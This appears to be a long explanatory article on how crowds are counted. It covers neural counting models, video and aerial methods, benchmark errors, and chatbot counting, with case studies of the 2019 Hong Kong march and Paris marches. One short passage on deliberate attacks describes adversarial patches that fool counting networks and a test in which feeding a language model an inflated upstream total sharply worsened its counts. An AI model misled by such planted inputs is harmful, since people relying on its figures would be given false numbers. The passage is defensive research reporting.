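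Song and colleagues trained the network on random crops of 128 by 128 pixels, each with 1,024 proposals. A crop with 30 heads therefore has 30 matched proposals and 994 unmatched ones, and the factor of 0.5 reduces the influence of the unmatched majority. The location loss trains the network to shift the matched points onto the heads.

A new photograph has no annotated heads, so there is nothing to match. The program counts every proposal with a confidence above 0.5 and discards the rest. A hundred half-hidden heads with a confidence of 0.45 each therefore add nothing to the count, whereas a density map could give each of them 0.45 of a person and add 45. If the operator lowers the threshold to 0.4, the program counts all hundred. Any published count from a point-based model therefore depends on the threshold as well as on the photograph.

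Such models make two characteristic mistakes, which Abousamra and colleagues call phantom dots, where one person gets several points, and collapsed dots, where several people share one. They tried to prevent both by adjusting the peaks in the network's confidence during training. If a patch of the photograph has four annotated heads, training makes the four most prominent peaks more distinct and flattens any others. Liu and colleagues (2023) handled uneven crowds in *Point-Query Quadtree for Crowd Counting, Localization, and More* by splitting a point into several where people are packed closely, so the program uses fewer points on empty pavement.

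### Counting in video

Adding up the counts from each frame of a footbridge camera's video would count the same people many times. The traditional remedy is an automated flow count. A detector finds the people in each frame. A tracker predicts where each person will be in the next frame and links that person to a detection near the predicted position. The linked detections form a track, and the program adds one to the count when a track crosses a virtual line across the picture. OpenGov Asia describes a Hong Kong system that works this way on tablet cameras, which the system's developer positioned so that their views did not overlap.

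Counting the people who cross a line is less error-prone than counting tracks. If someone disappears behind a banner and reappears with a new track, a program that counts tracks will record two people, whereas one that counts crossings will be wrong only if the track breaks at the line. But tracking still depends on detection, so it gets worse in dense crowds for the same reasons detection does. Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) add in *Crowded Video Individual Counting Informed by Social Grouping and Spatial-Temporal Displacement Priors* that the computation required can grow with the square of the number of people.

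Some programs combine a density map with an estimate of walking speed, so they don't need to follow individuals. If there are two people per square metre at a line 10 metres long, and they walk across it at one metre per second, then 20 people cross every second, or 1,200 a minute.

The German Aerospace Center (DLR) took a simpler approach with a system it announced in 2020. According to DLR's *AI counts participants at mass gatherings* (2020), the system could work from a blurred phone video posted on YouTube. The researchers marked the part of the picture to analyse, estimated how fast the crowd was moving, and chose how often to take a frame so that each one showed different people. They could then add the counts together. If the marked area covers 20 metres of road and people walk at one metre per second, taking one frame every 20 seconds shows each person once. If they walk at 0.8 metres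 per second instead, a fifth of the people in each frame were also in the previous one, and the total is 25 per cent too high.

DLR's Reza Bahmanyar said the system's preliminary estimate for one rally was "astonishingly close" to the police figure, though he acknowledged the error rate was still high. The police figure was itself an estimate. The system recorded only statistics and could not recognise anyone.

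More recent work drops the line and counts the different people who appear anywhere in the video. The program counts everyone in the first frame, then adds the newcomers in each later frame. If the first frame shows 40 people and the next three show 12, 9 and 15 newcomers, the total is 76. Deciding who is new is hard. Somebody already counted who is hidden by a banner in one sampled frame and visible in the next will look like a newcomer, so the count can still be too high.

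Earlier versions paired people one to one between frames, which is fragile in a crowd. *Video Individual Counting and Tracking from Moving Drones* (Fan, Wan and colleagues, 2026) explains that one wrong pairing can lead to others, because people left without their true partners may be paired with somebody else's. Lu and colleagues instead match each person to a small group, since the count doesn't depend on which member of the group somebody is, as long as the group has not grown. They also take into account how far people can walk in the two or three seconds between sampled frames. Fan and colleagues compare several small patches of each head, so that one bad match has less effect, and then divide the density map into people who stayed, arrived and left. Each team reported cutting the error by more than a third on its own footage.

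### From aerial photographs to one number

No single photograph can show individual heads across a large demonstration. In September 2015 demonstrators calling for Catalan independence filled 3.2 miles of Barcelona, and a team at the University of Central Florida analysed 67 aerial images of the route. The university's *Researchers perform world's first automated mass-crowd count* (2015) reports that the software produced counts for all the images within 30 minutes, while counting by hand could take up to a week. Albert Satorra, a statistician at Pompeu Fabra University in Barcelona, then led a review of the results and estimated the whole crowd at about 530,000, well below the organisers' claim.

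Haroon Idrees, who ran the Florida analysis, had earlier developed a method that combined head detection with two measures of texture, because he had found no single cue reliable in dense crowds. P2PNet and similar models have since replaced such combinations, but a survey still involves counting the people in each image separately and adding up the counts.

A drone pilot usually takes more photographs than the count needs, overlapping them so that no part of the crowd is missed. Adding up the counts from all of them would count the people in the overlaps twice. With ten photographs in a row, each sharing a fifth of its view with the next, the total would be about 22 per cent too high for an evenly spread crowd. The analysts therefore choose a set that covers the site without overlapping, or trim the photographs along a landmark such as a pedestrian crossing.

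Monitor do Debate Político no Meio Digital's *Estimativa de Público* (2024) describes how a University of São Paulo research group used P2PNet to count people at a demonstration on the city's Avenida Paulista on 25 February 2024. The team took 43 photographs between 3 and 5 p.m. and selected eleven that covered the length of the demonstration without overlapping. They cut each photograph into eight tiles, ran P2PNet on every tile, and reassembled the images with the points marked. They counted 45,030 people at 5 p.m., plus or minus 5,400, and estimated 185,000 at the 3 p.m. peak.

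The software divides a photograph into tiles to preserve its resolution. If the photograph is 4,000 pixels wide and a head in it is 12 pixels across, shrinking the picture to 1,000 pixels wide leaves the head 3 pixels across. Tiling keeps heads at full size, but the software may count a head on the border between two tiles twice or not at all.

The margin of 5,400 is 12 per cent of the total, which was the average error the team gave for P2PNet on aerial images with more than 500 people. The individual points are less reliable, with only about 73 in 100 falling on a real person. The total can be more accurate because false points partly make up for missed heads, so a fairly accurate total does not prove that the software found the right people.

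Timing is another source of error, because a drone takes several minutes to fly along a route and the crowd may be moving. A drone flying in the same direction as a march can photograph the same people twice, while one flying the other way may miss people who pass between photographs.

### Transformers, fewer labels and general-purpose models

Most of the networks described so far are convolutional. They apply small filters across the image and build up a wider view in stages. A transformer compares each part of the image directly with the others, so it can use the clearer crowd in front to interpret a blurred patch at the far end of a street. Developers have built both density and point-based counters on transformers, but these have no clear lead over other designs. *CrowdCue* (Farazi, Ciftler and colleagues, 2026) includes a table of recent methods in which the leading transformer, convolutional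 and graph-based designs of 2025 score within about one person per image of each other on the same standard test.

Labelling is a bigger practical obstacle. ShanghaiTech, a collection of 1,198 images that most developers use, contains 330,165 annotated heads. Marking them at two seconds each would take more than 180 hours. *Exclusivity-Guided Mask Learning for Semi-Supervised Crowd Instance Segmentation and Counting* (2026) reviews ways of training on a small labelled set and many unlabelled photographs. Most of the point-based methods use two networks. A teacher network marks heads on the unlabelled images, and a student network learns from those marks together with the human ones. The student can also learn the teacher's mistakes, so one method built on P2PNet uses only the image patches where the teacher's confidence is highest.

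Another method trains the network partly on unlabelled images. A section of a photograph cannot contain more people than the whole, so the method penalises the network whenever its counts break that rule. This teaches the network to rank crowds by size, but it still needs some labelled images to turn the ranking into numbers.

A developer can also start from a foundation model, a large network that somebody else has trained on a large, varied set of images. *DCA-MoE* (2026) uses DINOv3, which learned general visual features without human labels. It leaves DINOv3 unchanged and trains only the later layers to count, which reduces the number of values that training must adjust. These layers include three branches that cover areas of different sizes around each point, and a router that adjusts the mix of branches across the image so that it can treat dense and sparse areas differently. The paper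 acknowledges that it does not show DINOv3 to be a better starting point than its rivals.

Some foundation models can count without training on crowds. SAM 3, released by Meta in November 2025, takes a short phrase such as "person" and outlines every matching object. *SAM 3* (2025) counts objects by adding up the outlines with a confidence above 0.5, and reports that the model sometimes outlines both the individuals and the group they form. The counting tests used images with only two to ten objects, so they are weak evidence of how well the model would count a demonstration.

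AlYabis and colleagues tried a counter built on SAM 3 on the Hajj videos. It was more accurate overall than counting with boxes, because an outline can fit the visible part of a person. But in the densest areas, it merged pilgrims in near-identical white clothing into single outlines, and its count tended to fall as the true number of people rose. A point-based model trained on ShanghaiTech counted about twice as many people as were present across the eight main videos, yet it was the most accurate of the three on frames with more than 300 people. In a crowd filmed from above, the head is often the only part of a person visible.

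Vision-language models, which accept images and reply in text, write a count as they would any other word, without adding up a map or a set of points that somebody could inspect. Farazi and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model by the standards of 2026. Before any extra training, it rarely gave a number in the requested format. After training on about 5,000 examples, it always did. It then miscounted by an average of about 82 people per image, roughly the same as specialist networks less than a thousandth of its size. It could also write an explanation of its count, but it had learned to do so from sample explanations in its training data, so the text is poor evidence of how it reached the number.

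Farazi and colleagues then gave the model output from P2PNet. A coloured heatmap of the crowd made the model's counts less accurate, while P2PNet's total made them more accurate. The total worked best as printed digits in a second image, which reduced the average miscount to about 63. The researchers conclude that the model can use a total it is given but cannot work one out from a heatmap. A simpler explanation for part of the result is that they had rescaled every heatmap to the same range of colours, so each one showed where people were concentrated but not how many there were.

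The combination also beat P2PNet alone, which had an average miscount of about 84. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the language model was trained on all four image collections in the test, while this version of P2PNet was trained on only one.

### Counting without images

A mobile operator can estimate the size of a crowd without a camera by counting the phones connected to the masts around a square and scaling the number up. If it finds 12,000 phones, it has 30 per cent of the market, and nine people in ten carry a phone, the estimate is 12,000 ÷ 0.3 ÷ 0.9, or about 44,000 people. The masts also serve nearby homes and offices, so the operator has to subtract the number it would expect on an ordinary day. The accuracy of the estimate also depends on whether people in the crowd use the same mix of networks as everyone else.

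Wi-Fi sensors work over shorter distances. A phone searching for a network sends out brief radio messages that include a device address, and the sensor counts the different addresses it receives. Many phones now change this address regularly to prevent tracking, so the sensor can count one phone several times. Another technique doesn't need phones. Human bodies absorb and scatter radio waves, so after calibration with groups of known size, a receiver can use changes in the signal to estimate how many people are standing between it and a transmitter.

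If a phone keeps the same identifier throughout an event, its signals can show when it arrived and left. These times would give the average length of stay, which a single photograph cannot show and which can be used to estimate total attendance. But the identifier may also let the operator work out whose phone it was, which is not necessary for counting heads in a photograph.

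## How accurate are machine counts?

On the photographs developers use to compare counting software, a leading model's average error is between 4 and 14 per cent of the average crowd size. Counting software is usually less accurate on photographs that differ from those it was trained on, and photographs of demonstrations usually differ from them.

### What an average error hides

The usual score is the mean absolute error, the average size of the miscount per image, whether it was too high or too low:

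mean absolute error = (1/N) × sum of |predicted count − true count|

N is the number of images. Some researchers also report a percentage error, which divides each miscount by the true count before averaging. *Multi-Modal Hyper-Graph Fusion for Low-Light Crowd Counting* (2026) uses both measures.

Suppose a program counts 105 people in a photograph of 100, 190 in a photograph of 200, and 2,400 in a photograph of 3,000. The miscounts are 5, 10 and 600, so the mean absolute error is 205. The percentage errors are 5, 5 and 20 per cent, which average 10 per cent. But the program found only 2,695 of the 3,300 people, so its total is 18 per cent too low. Neither average shows this error in the total, which anyone estimating the size of a demonstration needs to know.

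A few packed photographs can account for most of the error. Farazi and colleagues broke down the results of their vision-language model, before they gave it any help from P2PNet, by the size of the crowd:

| People in the photograph | Test photographs | Average miss |
|---|---|---|
| Under 50 | 171 | 9 |
| 50–200 | 498 | 16 |
| 200–500 | 378 | 53 |
| 500–1,000 | 160 | 144 |
| Over 1,000 | 125 | 449 |

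The model's count was off by an average of 82 people per photograph. The most crowded 9 per cent of photographs accounted for more than half of the total miscount, and in these the model consistently counted too few people. For a large rally, the likely error is more than five times the average.

A second score, the root mean squared error, helps to expose this. It squares each miscount before averaging and then takes the square root, so large miscounts weigh more. If every miscount were the same size, the two scores would be equal. The best model in *CLIP-EBC* (2024) had a mean absolute error of 58.2 on one large test and a root mean squared error of 268.5. A model would get roughly those scores if its counts were off by about 32 people in 99 of every 100 photographs and by about 2,670 in the other one.

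### Benchmarks and scores

Developers compare their models on a few public photograph collections, in which annotators clicked once on each head they could see. The number of clicks is the ground truth. Part A of ShanghaiTech contains photos of dense crowds from the internet, and Part B contains street scenes. The images in UCF-QNRF and NWPU-Crowd also came from the internet, and NWPU-Crowd includes some scenes with nobody in them. JHU-Crowd++ has 4,372 images and is similar in size to NWPU-Crowd.

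The table gives scores for the largest model in *ZIP* (Ma, Sanchez and Guha, 2025), which is among the most accurate on all four collections shown. The last column divides the model's average error by the average number of people per photograph in the whole collection, so it is only a rough guide.

| Collection | Images | Fewest and most people | Average people | Average miss | Miss as a share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
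| ShanghaiTech A | 482 | 33–3,138 | 501 | 47.8 | 10% |
| ShanghaiTech B | 716 | 9–576 | 123 | 5.5 | 4% |
| UCF-QNRF | 1,535 | 49–12,865 | 815 | 69.4 | 9% |
| NWPU-Crowd | 5,109 | 0–20,033 | 417 | 60.1 | 14% |

Progress on ShanghaiTech A was fast and then slowed. MCNN, an early neural network from 2016, was off by 110 people on average. CSRNet cut this error to 68 in 2018, and P2PNet cut it to 52 in 2021. The best model of 2024 had an average error of 47.4, and three leading models of 2025 had average errors between 47.8 and 48.9.

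The order of those four models means little. Part A has only 182 test photographs, so miscounting one of them by 600 people adds 3.3 to the average error, more than twice the gap between the first model and the fourth.

The best 2026 result in Farazi and colleagues' tests came from pairing their language model with STEERER, a specialist network with a separate version for each collection. The pair's counts were off by an average of 42.5 people across the four collections, compared with 43.6 for STEERER alone, which the researchers treat as a tie.

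Test scores may also overstate a model's accuracy when the correct counts are public, because developers can tune the model to those photographs, even unintentionally. NWPU-Crowd's organisers therefore keep the counts for 1,500 test photographs secret and score submissions on their own server. One version of the model in *CLIP-EBC* was off by an average of 36.6 people on the 500 validation photographs, whose counts are public, and by 61.3 on the test photographs. The test photographs may be harder, but a score on photographs with public counts is a poor guide to a model's accuracy on new ones.

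### Domain shift

Domain shift is the loss of accuracy when a model is used on images unlike those it was trained on. Researchers measure it by training a model on one collection of images and testing it on others without adjustment, as in *Granular Ball Guided Stable Latent Domain Discovery for Domain-General Crowd Counting* (2026).

Farazi and colleagues tested a version of P2PNet trained only on ShanghaiTech Part A. On Part A's test photographs, its counts were off by 61 people on average, more than P2PNet's published error, partly because they shrank the largest images. On Part B, the average error was 22 people, but those street scenes contain far fewer people, so the error rose from about 12 to 18 per cent of the average crowd. Ma and colleagues' model, which was trained on Part B, was off by only 5.5 people on average there.

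*Parameter-Efficient Domain Adaption for CSI Crowd-Counting via Self-Supervised Learning with Adapter Modules* (2026) states that a leading model's error can rise by more than 200 to 300 per cent between ShanghaiTech and UCF-QNRF. Part of any such rise comes from larger crowds rather than unfamiliar images, because UCF-QNRF's photographs contain more people to miscount. P2PNet's average error doubled on UCF-QNRF, to 122 people, but rose only from about 12 to 15 per cent of the crowd.

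In a cleaner test, Farazi and colleagues trained their language model with and without NWPU-Crowd, then tested both versions on the same NWPU-Crowd photographs. Leaving the dataset out of the training raised the average error from 103 people to 134, or by 31 per cent. This still overstates the effect of domain shift somewhat, because the version trained without NWPU-Crowd also had fewer than half as many training photographs.

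### What changes at a protest

Khan and colleagues list the common causes of miscounts, including people hidden from view, unevenly spread crowds, confusing backgrounds, and changes in light and weather. All of these can occur at a single demonstration. Simple geometry shows how large the effect of some of these causes could be.

The higher the camera, the fewer pixels each head covers. If a photograph 4,000 pixels wide covers 100 metres of street, a head 20 centimetres across is 8 pixels wide. From twice the height, the same head is 4 pixels wide and covers a quarter of the area in the image. A model trained on larger heads may miss it.

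A low camera angle hides people behind one another. If people of equal height stand in a line half a metre apart, and their heads are 25 centimetres tall, a camera looking down at 45 degrees can see every head in full. At 10 degrees, it can see only the top 9 centimetres of each head behind the first.

Banners also hide people from the camera, especially at low angles. When the camera points 10 degrees below horizontal, a banner five metres wide whose top edge is a metre above the crowd hides everyone within 5.7 metres behind it. That is an area of 28 square metres, or about 57 people at two per square metre. At 45 degrees the same banner hides about ten people, and from directly overhead it hides almost nobody.

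Umbrellas and trees hide people even from aerial cameras. An umbrella a metre across covers about 0.8 square metres, enough to hide one or two people at the same density. A row of trees in leaf can hide hundreds. All these obstacles make the count too low, so their errors add up instead of cancelling out.

Darkness reduces the contrast between heads and the background. Thermal cameras can help because they record body heat. DroneRGBT, a dataset that Khan and colleagues list, has 3,600 drone images for training models that combine thermal and ordinary pictures.

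Software can also count people who aren't there. When Farazi and colleagues ran P2PNet on 35 photographs with nobody in them, it correctly counted zero in only three. Its average count was 209, and its count for one photograph was 2,334. They blame density maps, which pick up small amounts from textured backgrounds. That may explain why STEERER, which uses density maps, averaged about 11 people on the same photographs, but it doesn't fit P2PNet, which marks individual points. P2PNet must have given each of those 2,334 nonexistent heads a confidence score above 50 per cent. Anyone using it at a protest should check for points placed on trees, paving and banners.

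### Label errors and deliberate attacks

The people who label these collections sometimes miss a head, which lowers the total. They also click on different parts of the head, which makes training harder but doesn't change the total. Khan and colleagues note that overlapping bodies are difficult for annotators as well as for software.

If annotators miss one head in ten at the back of every dense crowd, a model that copies them perfectly will also miss one in ten there, and its measured error will be zero. Having two people label each photograph catches careless mistakes, but not heads that neither can see. Researchers have paid more attention to where annotators click than to how many heads they miss, so the size of this error is unclear.

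Someone could also deliberately cause a miscount. Image-recognition networks are vulnerable to adversarial patches, which are patterns computed to mislead a network and then printed or pasted into the scene. Counting networks are also vulnerable in principle. They add up evidence from each part of the image, so a patch that made one detect 500 heads on an empty lawn would add 500 to the total. These patches tend to work best on the network they were designed for, which is a reason to run a second, differently built model on any disputed photograph.

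Systems that pass numbers from one model to another are open to a simpler attack. Farazi and colleagues gave their language model the P2PNet total as printed digits. When they multiplied that number by ten, the average error rose from 63 people to 939, even though the model still had the photograph. They then trained another version with instructions that it could override the number, which reduced the average error to 581.

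### How errors add up

An estimate of a large demonstration usually combines counts from several photographs. As with nationwide totals, errors in these counts cancel out less when they have a common cause.

If eleven photographs each show 4,000 people and the software is typically off by 12 per cent, the typical error is 480 people per photograph. If the errors are independent, the typical error in the total grows with the square root of the number of photographs, so it is √11 × 480, or about 1,590 people. That is 3.6 per cent of the true total of 44,000.

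Now suppose the software counts 12 per cent too few people in every photograph because the drone flew too high. The total is then 11 × 480, or 5,280 people, too low. The error is still 12 per cent, and it would be the same with a thousand photographs.

Real errors are usually a mixture. When the crowds are equal, the two parts combine as follows:

(error in total)² = (shared error)² + (independent error)² ÷ number of photographs

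An error of 8 per cent shared by all the photographs and an independent error of 9 per cent in each also give an error of about 12 per cent in a single photograph. Over eleven photographs, the typical error in the total is 8.4 per cent, and adding more photographs cannot bring it below 8 per cent.

Errors also cancel less when some photographs contain many more people than others. If one photograph contains half of all the people and the rest are split equally among ten others, independent errors of 12 per cent in each count produce a typical error of 6.3 per cent in the total, compared with 3.6 per cent if all eleven crowds were the same size.

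Photographs of one demonstration share the same camera, weather, altitude, model and confidence threshold. Training can also add a common bias. Ma and colleagues found that more than 95 per cent of the small blocks into which programs divide benchmark photographs contain nobody, and they argue that the usual training method therefore biases models towards undercounting. Some models overcount instead, and a point-based model counted about twice as many pilgrims as were present in the Hajj videos. It is still safer to assume that most of the error is shared across the photographs, as the São Paulo team in effect did when it applied the full 12 per cent to its eleven-photograph total.

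Analysts can detect a consistent error in the software by having people count heads in a random sample of tiles from the day's photographs. If the people find 1,000 heads and the software finds 880 in the same tiles, the analysts can divide the software's total by 0.88. The corrected total still omits anyone the human counters couldn't see.

### Errors outside the photograph

Benchmark scores measure how accurately software counts the people in a given picture. They don't account for people outside the picture, such as those in a side street that a drone didn't photograph. If the pictures show only four-fifths of the crowd, even a perfect count of the people in them will be 20 per cent too low.

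The scores also don't include the error from photographing a crowd at the wrong time. A team that photographed the São Paulo crowd only at 5 p.m. would have reported less than a quarter of the 3 p.m. peak, an error far larger than any difference in accuracy between leading models.

Some video benchmarks test whether software can count distinct individuals as people come and go. Lu and colleagues report a relative error of 10.4 per cent on one of these, SenseCrowd, where older methods that track people or count them crossing a line almost fail. Another benchmark has five test scenes, each containing between 133 and 1,040 people. These tests give little idea of the error in a figure for total attendance, because they cover only people moving through one camera's view and not someone who leaves the square at two o'clock and returns at four.

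### General-purpose AI models

Anyone can now upload a photograph of a rally to a chatbot and ask how many people are in it. Evidence from 2026 shows that current models count small groups of objects fairly well, but not reliably. There is little reason to trust their counts of dense crowds.

The most favourable scores come from Roboflow's *Object Counting Benchmark* (2026), a test by a company that sells computer-vision tools. In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 answered 92.8 per cent of its questions correctly, Gemini 4 Neon 92.3 per cent and GPT-6.2 Sol 88.3 per cent. The scores of individual runs differ in steps of about 1.35 percentage points, which suggests the test has only about 74 questions.

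Harder tests give much lower scores. *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) contains visual questions that three people each answered correctly on their own. GPT-6 Astra, the best of eight models on the counting questions, got 27.5 per cent of them right at least once in three attempts. The researchers had removed questions that models could already answer, so the score shows that models can still fail at counts that look easy, but not how often this happens in ordinary use.

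*An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) tests performance on tasks that require scanning a whole picture. Four of the tasks involve counting things such as shapes and regions, with five questions each. GPT-5.5 answered three of those 20 questions correctly, while people averaged nearly 19. The sample is small, but the gap is too wide to be due to chance. Newer models have come out since.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested how reliably 18 models answered 544 simple questions, including how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture had no steam rising from them. The five best models were right 96 to 98 per cent of the time on a single attempt. Their average fell to 86 per cent when they had to be right every time, over repeated attempts and close variants of the same question.

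Visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers, and giving the models more time to reason helped much less with perception than with text. Perception here includes identifying colours as well as counting, so the figure is not an error rate for counting. But the results suggest that telling a chatbot to think harder about a photograph is unlikely to fix its count.

None of these four tests measures counts in the thousands. *UNICBench* (Rong, Han and colleagues, 2026) comes closer, as its 5,508 image questions include 150 photographs of dense crowds. GPT-5 was off by an average of 2.5 on questions with up to 10 objects, 11 on those with 11 to 100, and 312 on those with more than 100. GPT-4o, an older model, did better on questions with more than 100 objects, with an average error of 238. Gemini 2.5 Pro came within 10 per cent of the true number on only 37.5 per cent of the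 questions. All three models date from 2024 or 2025, so their successors may do better.

A small model can fail on dense crowds because of low image resolution. Farazi and colleagues shrank every photograph to at most 512 pixels on each side before giving it to their model, which can leave a distant head only a pixel or two wide. The same model outperformed the specialist models on empty scenes, correctly counting zero people in 33 of the 35.

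These tests mostly measure how well a model counts by looking at an image. A general-purpose model with access to other software could instead run a specialist counting program on full-size tiles and report the total. The accuracy of that total would depend mainly on the counting program, and anyone checking it would need the marked photographs as well as the model's answer.

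## Can a machine count a whole march?

Software that counts people crossing a line on a march route misses the marchers who never cross it. Estimating the whole march also requires asking people on the street which parts of the route they walked. A team in Hong Kong combined the software count with such a survey on 1 July 2019 and published its method in detail. In Paris, the research and consulting firm Occurrence has counted dozens of marches for news organisations, mostly with a sensor at a single point.

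### Hong Kong, 1 July 2019

Hong Kong's annual 1 July march took place in 2019 during mass protests against a bill to allow extraditions to mainland China. Organisers had claimed a million people for a march on 9 June and two million for another a week later, while the police had estimated peaks of 240,000 and 338,000. Edwin Chow, a geographer at Texas State University, and his colleagues set out to count the 1 July march both by hand and by machine. His colleagues included Paul Yip, who had counted the 2003 and 2004 marches, and Kwan-Po Wong, who worked for C&R Wise AI, the company that supplied the software.

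The team used two checkpoints, as Yip had in 2004. Checkpoint A was a bridge at Percival Street, near the start of the route, and checkpoint B a bridge at Arsenal Street, near the end. At each, six or seven volunteers counted marchers for one minute in every five. The team set up seven iPads, three at A and four at B, pointing steeply down at the road. These ran YOLOv3, a general-purpose object detector, and added one to the count whenever somebody crossed a virtual tripwire.

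The software could count continuously while the light was good enough, whereas volunteers counted for one minute in every five and multiplied the result by five. If 1,000 people pass in the minute that volunteers count and 600 pass in each of the next four, the volunteers' estimate is 5,000 and the true number is 3,400. Errors like this tend to cancel out over an afternoon, but errors caused by the volunteers' tiredness don't.

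Nobody could rehearse the march, so the team loaded seven versions of the software onto each iPad, each with a different confidence threshold for counting something as a person. Every half-hour, each iPad sent a one-minute video, analysts counted the people by hand, and the team used the version that had come closest to their count. At 6.16 p.m., for example, one version counted 635 people at A and the volunteers counted 600, so the team used that version's counts for the period.

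At B, the team also asked 500 marchers whether they had passed A, and 68.2 per cent had. The total is then:

N = N_A + (1 − θ) × N_B

N_A and N_B are the numbers of people who passed each checkpoint, and θ is the share of those at B who had already passed A. The first term covers everyone who passed A. The second adds the people who joined later, and multiplying by 1 − θ keeps the formula from counting anyone twice. Chow and colleagues averaged the hand and machine counts at each checkpoint, which gave:

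200,762 + 0.318 × 239,648 ≈ 276,970

The result is only partly a machine count. Volunteers supplied half of each average, and the value of θ came entirely from interviews.

### The rival figures

Reuters' *Mass movement* (2019) lists the public figures from that week as 550,000 from the organisers, 190,000 from the police and 265,000 from the Hong Kong Public Opinion Research Institute (HKPORI). The police figure was for the peak, so it is compatible with the count's total of 277,000. The organisers' figure is much harder to reconcile with the count. Even if nobody had passed both bridges, the two averaged counts would add up to only 440,000, so the organisers' figure would require another 110,000 people to have marched without passing either bridge.

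The HKPORI figure is weak confirmation, although it looks like a close match. In a press release on the day, HKPORI (2019) said it was only providing a platform for counts by teachers and school students, who stood at the same two junctions. It added that the true attendance should be 1.3 to 1.6 times their count, because some marchers would miss the counting points. It is unclear whether the 265,000 already includes that adjustment. If it doesn't, the figures no longer match, because HKPORI's rule would put the total between 345,000 and 424,000.

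The 265,000 figure may not be independent of the team's own count. Deng, in *Hong Kong start-up behind protest crowd-counting using AI*, attributes it to Wong's project with Chow and Yip. Reuters and Chow and colleagues both credit it to HKPORI, so Deng may be mistaken, but if Deng is right, the team's count matched an earlier version of the same count.

Reuters also made an estimate, which Chow and colleagues describe. Its team counted the people in dozens of 30-second videos, filmed at irregular intervals near Arsenal Street, and got about 220,000. This estimates how many people passed checkpoint B, so it leaves out anyone who went home before reaching it.

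### How far to trust 276,970

The hand and machine counts agreed at one checkpoint and were far apart at the other:

| | Volunteers | Software | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint A | 202,825 | 198,698 | 200,762 |
| Checkpoint B, people counted | 135,525 | 223,395 | |
| Checkpoint B, with the evening filled in | 190,387 | 288,909 | 239,648 |
| Estimated total | 263,368 | 290,571 | 276,970 |

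Chow and colleagues give a 95 per cent confidence interval of 263,663 to 290,276, or about 13,300 either way. This interval is too narrow because it excludes both of the estimates behind the average. The total from the volunteers' counts alone is just below the range, and the total from the software's counts alone is just above it.

It is narrow because it covers only sampling error, meaning the luck of which marchers answered the survey and random variation in how many people walked past. It assumes that the counts themselves were otherwise correct. On that assumption the typical error in the count at A is the square root of 200,762, or about 450 people, and nobody counts 200,000 marchers from a bridge that accurately. If the counts at both checkpoints were 10 per cent too high, the total would be about 28,000 too high, twice the published margin. (There is also a puzzle in the arithmetic.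 Putting the published figures into the team's own formula for the margin gives about 9,800, not 13,300.)

The close agreement at A is weaker evidence than it seems. The team had chosen the software's settings to match hand counts, including the volunteers' own, so the software and the volunteers should have agreed even if the volunteers had miscounted. The disagreement at B is more informative because it remained even though the team had chosen the settings in the same way.

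Part of the count at B had to be estimated because marchers kept passing until about 8.45 p.m., after both counts had stopped. The light was too poor for the software after 7.19, and the volunteers stopped at about 7.30 because of a misunderstanding. The team fitted a curve to each set of counts and extended it to the end of the march. This added about 66,000 people to the software's count and 55,000 to the volunteers', or 23 and 29 per cent of the respective final totals. The curves fitted the earlier counts well, but that is limited evidence of how many people passed after dark.

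The software had already counted 65 per cent more people at B than the volunteers had before the team extended the curves, so the curves don't explain the disagreement. One possible cause is double counting. The four iPads at B filmed overlapping parts of the road, and if the weights the team used to allow for this were wrong, the total would have included some people twice. Another possible cause is changing light. Chow and colleagues write that they chose the settings again every half-hour, but also that they tuned the software at the beginning and did not adjust it as the light changed.

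Two checks suggest that the software's figure at B was too high. The first uses the number of people who left early. If 68.2 per cent of the 288,909 people counted at B had passed A, then about 197,000 of the 198,700 whom the software counted at A reached B, and only about 1,700 left between the two bridges. But volunteers at metro stations and bus stops counted 21,586 people dressed like protesters leaving during the march, and they couldn't count those who left on foot. Some of those counted may never have passed A, but probably not nearly all of them. The hand counts imply that about 73,000 left between the bridges, which is easier to believe.

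The Reuters estimate is the second check because it was a separate count at almost the same place. Its figure of 220,000 is about 30,000 above the volunteers' and 69,000 below the software's.

The total depends much less on B than on A. Only 31.8 per cent of the people at B enter the formula, so replacing the average there with the Reuters figure lowers the total by 6,000, to about 271,000. An error at A goes into the total in full, and the only check on the volunteers there was software that the team had tuned to agree with them. The survey also affects the total, since each percentage point in θ changes it by about 2,400, and interviewers may find it easier to stop people at the edge of a crowd than in the middle.

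At about four o'clock, some protesters who had waited for hours to get into Victoria Park, where the march began, broke through a police barricade and took Lockhart Road, which bypassed checkpoint A. The team had kept a spare device ready because of detours in June, and used it to count 22,772 people on Lockhart Road. Chow and colleagues did not add this count to the total because most of these people rejoined the main route and passed B, where they would be included by the formula as people who had missed A. If none of them had reached B, the total would have been about 8 per cent too low.

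The formula also leaves out anyone who passed neither checkpoint. In 2004, Yip added 10 per cent to account for these people. In 2019, the team judged that there were few of them and added nothing. Adding 10 per cent would have raised the total by 28,000.

The evidence seems to suggest a total between 240,000 and 320,000. This range is a judgement, and much less precise than the published interval, but it still rules out the organisers' figure of 550,000.

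### What the team chose not to record

The team pointed the cameras at the marchers' backs to avoid filming faces. This also helped the software, because signs, masks and fans often hide the front of a body. The iPads processed the video on the spot and sent only the counts and their own locations to an online spreadsheet. The team recorded only the one-minute clips for checking the software, partly for privacy and partly because five hours of video would have taken up too much storage.

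Chow and colleagues worried that facial recognition could intimidate peaceful protesters, and their design shows that a flow count doesn't need faces. But the design also means that nobody can replay the march to find out which count at B was right. The short clips might be enough to tell. One clip every half-hour from each iPad at B would make about ten per device, and a few people who had no part in the original count could review them in a day or two. The team's data are available only on request and with C&R Wise AI's permission.

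### Occurrence and the French press

France has the same dispute over numbers, usually between the police and the trade unions. In an interview, *Compter les manifestants* (Adary, Didier and Previeux, 2021), Occurrence's founder, Assaël Adary, describes his attempt to supply a third figure. In 2006 and 2007, the firm first looked for a way to count visitors at trade fairs. It counted its first march in 2008, but no news organisation published the result. When it tried again in 2017, Thomas Legrand, a commentator at the radio station France Inter, invited Adary to present the method to fifteen or twenty leading French editors and political journalists.

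The first joint count followed in March 2018, at a public-sector march in Paris. GXpress' *AFP French media groups up for the count* lists the news agency AFP, *Le Monde*, *Le Figaro* and Mediapart among the participants. By October 2020, Occurrence had counted nearly 40 marches for about 70 news organisations.

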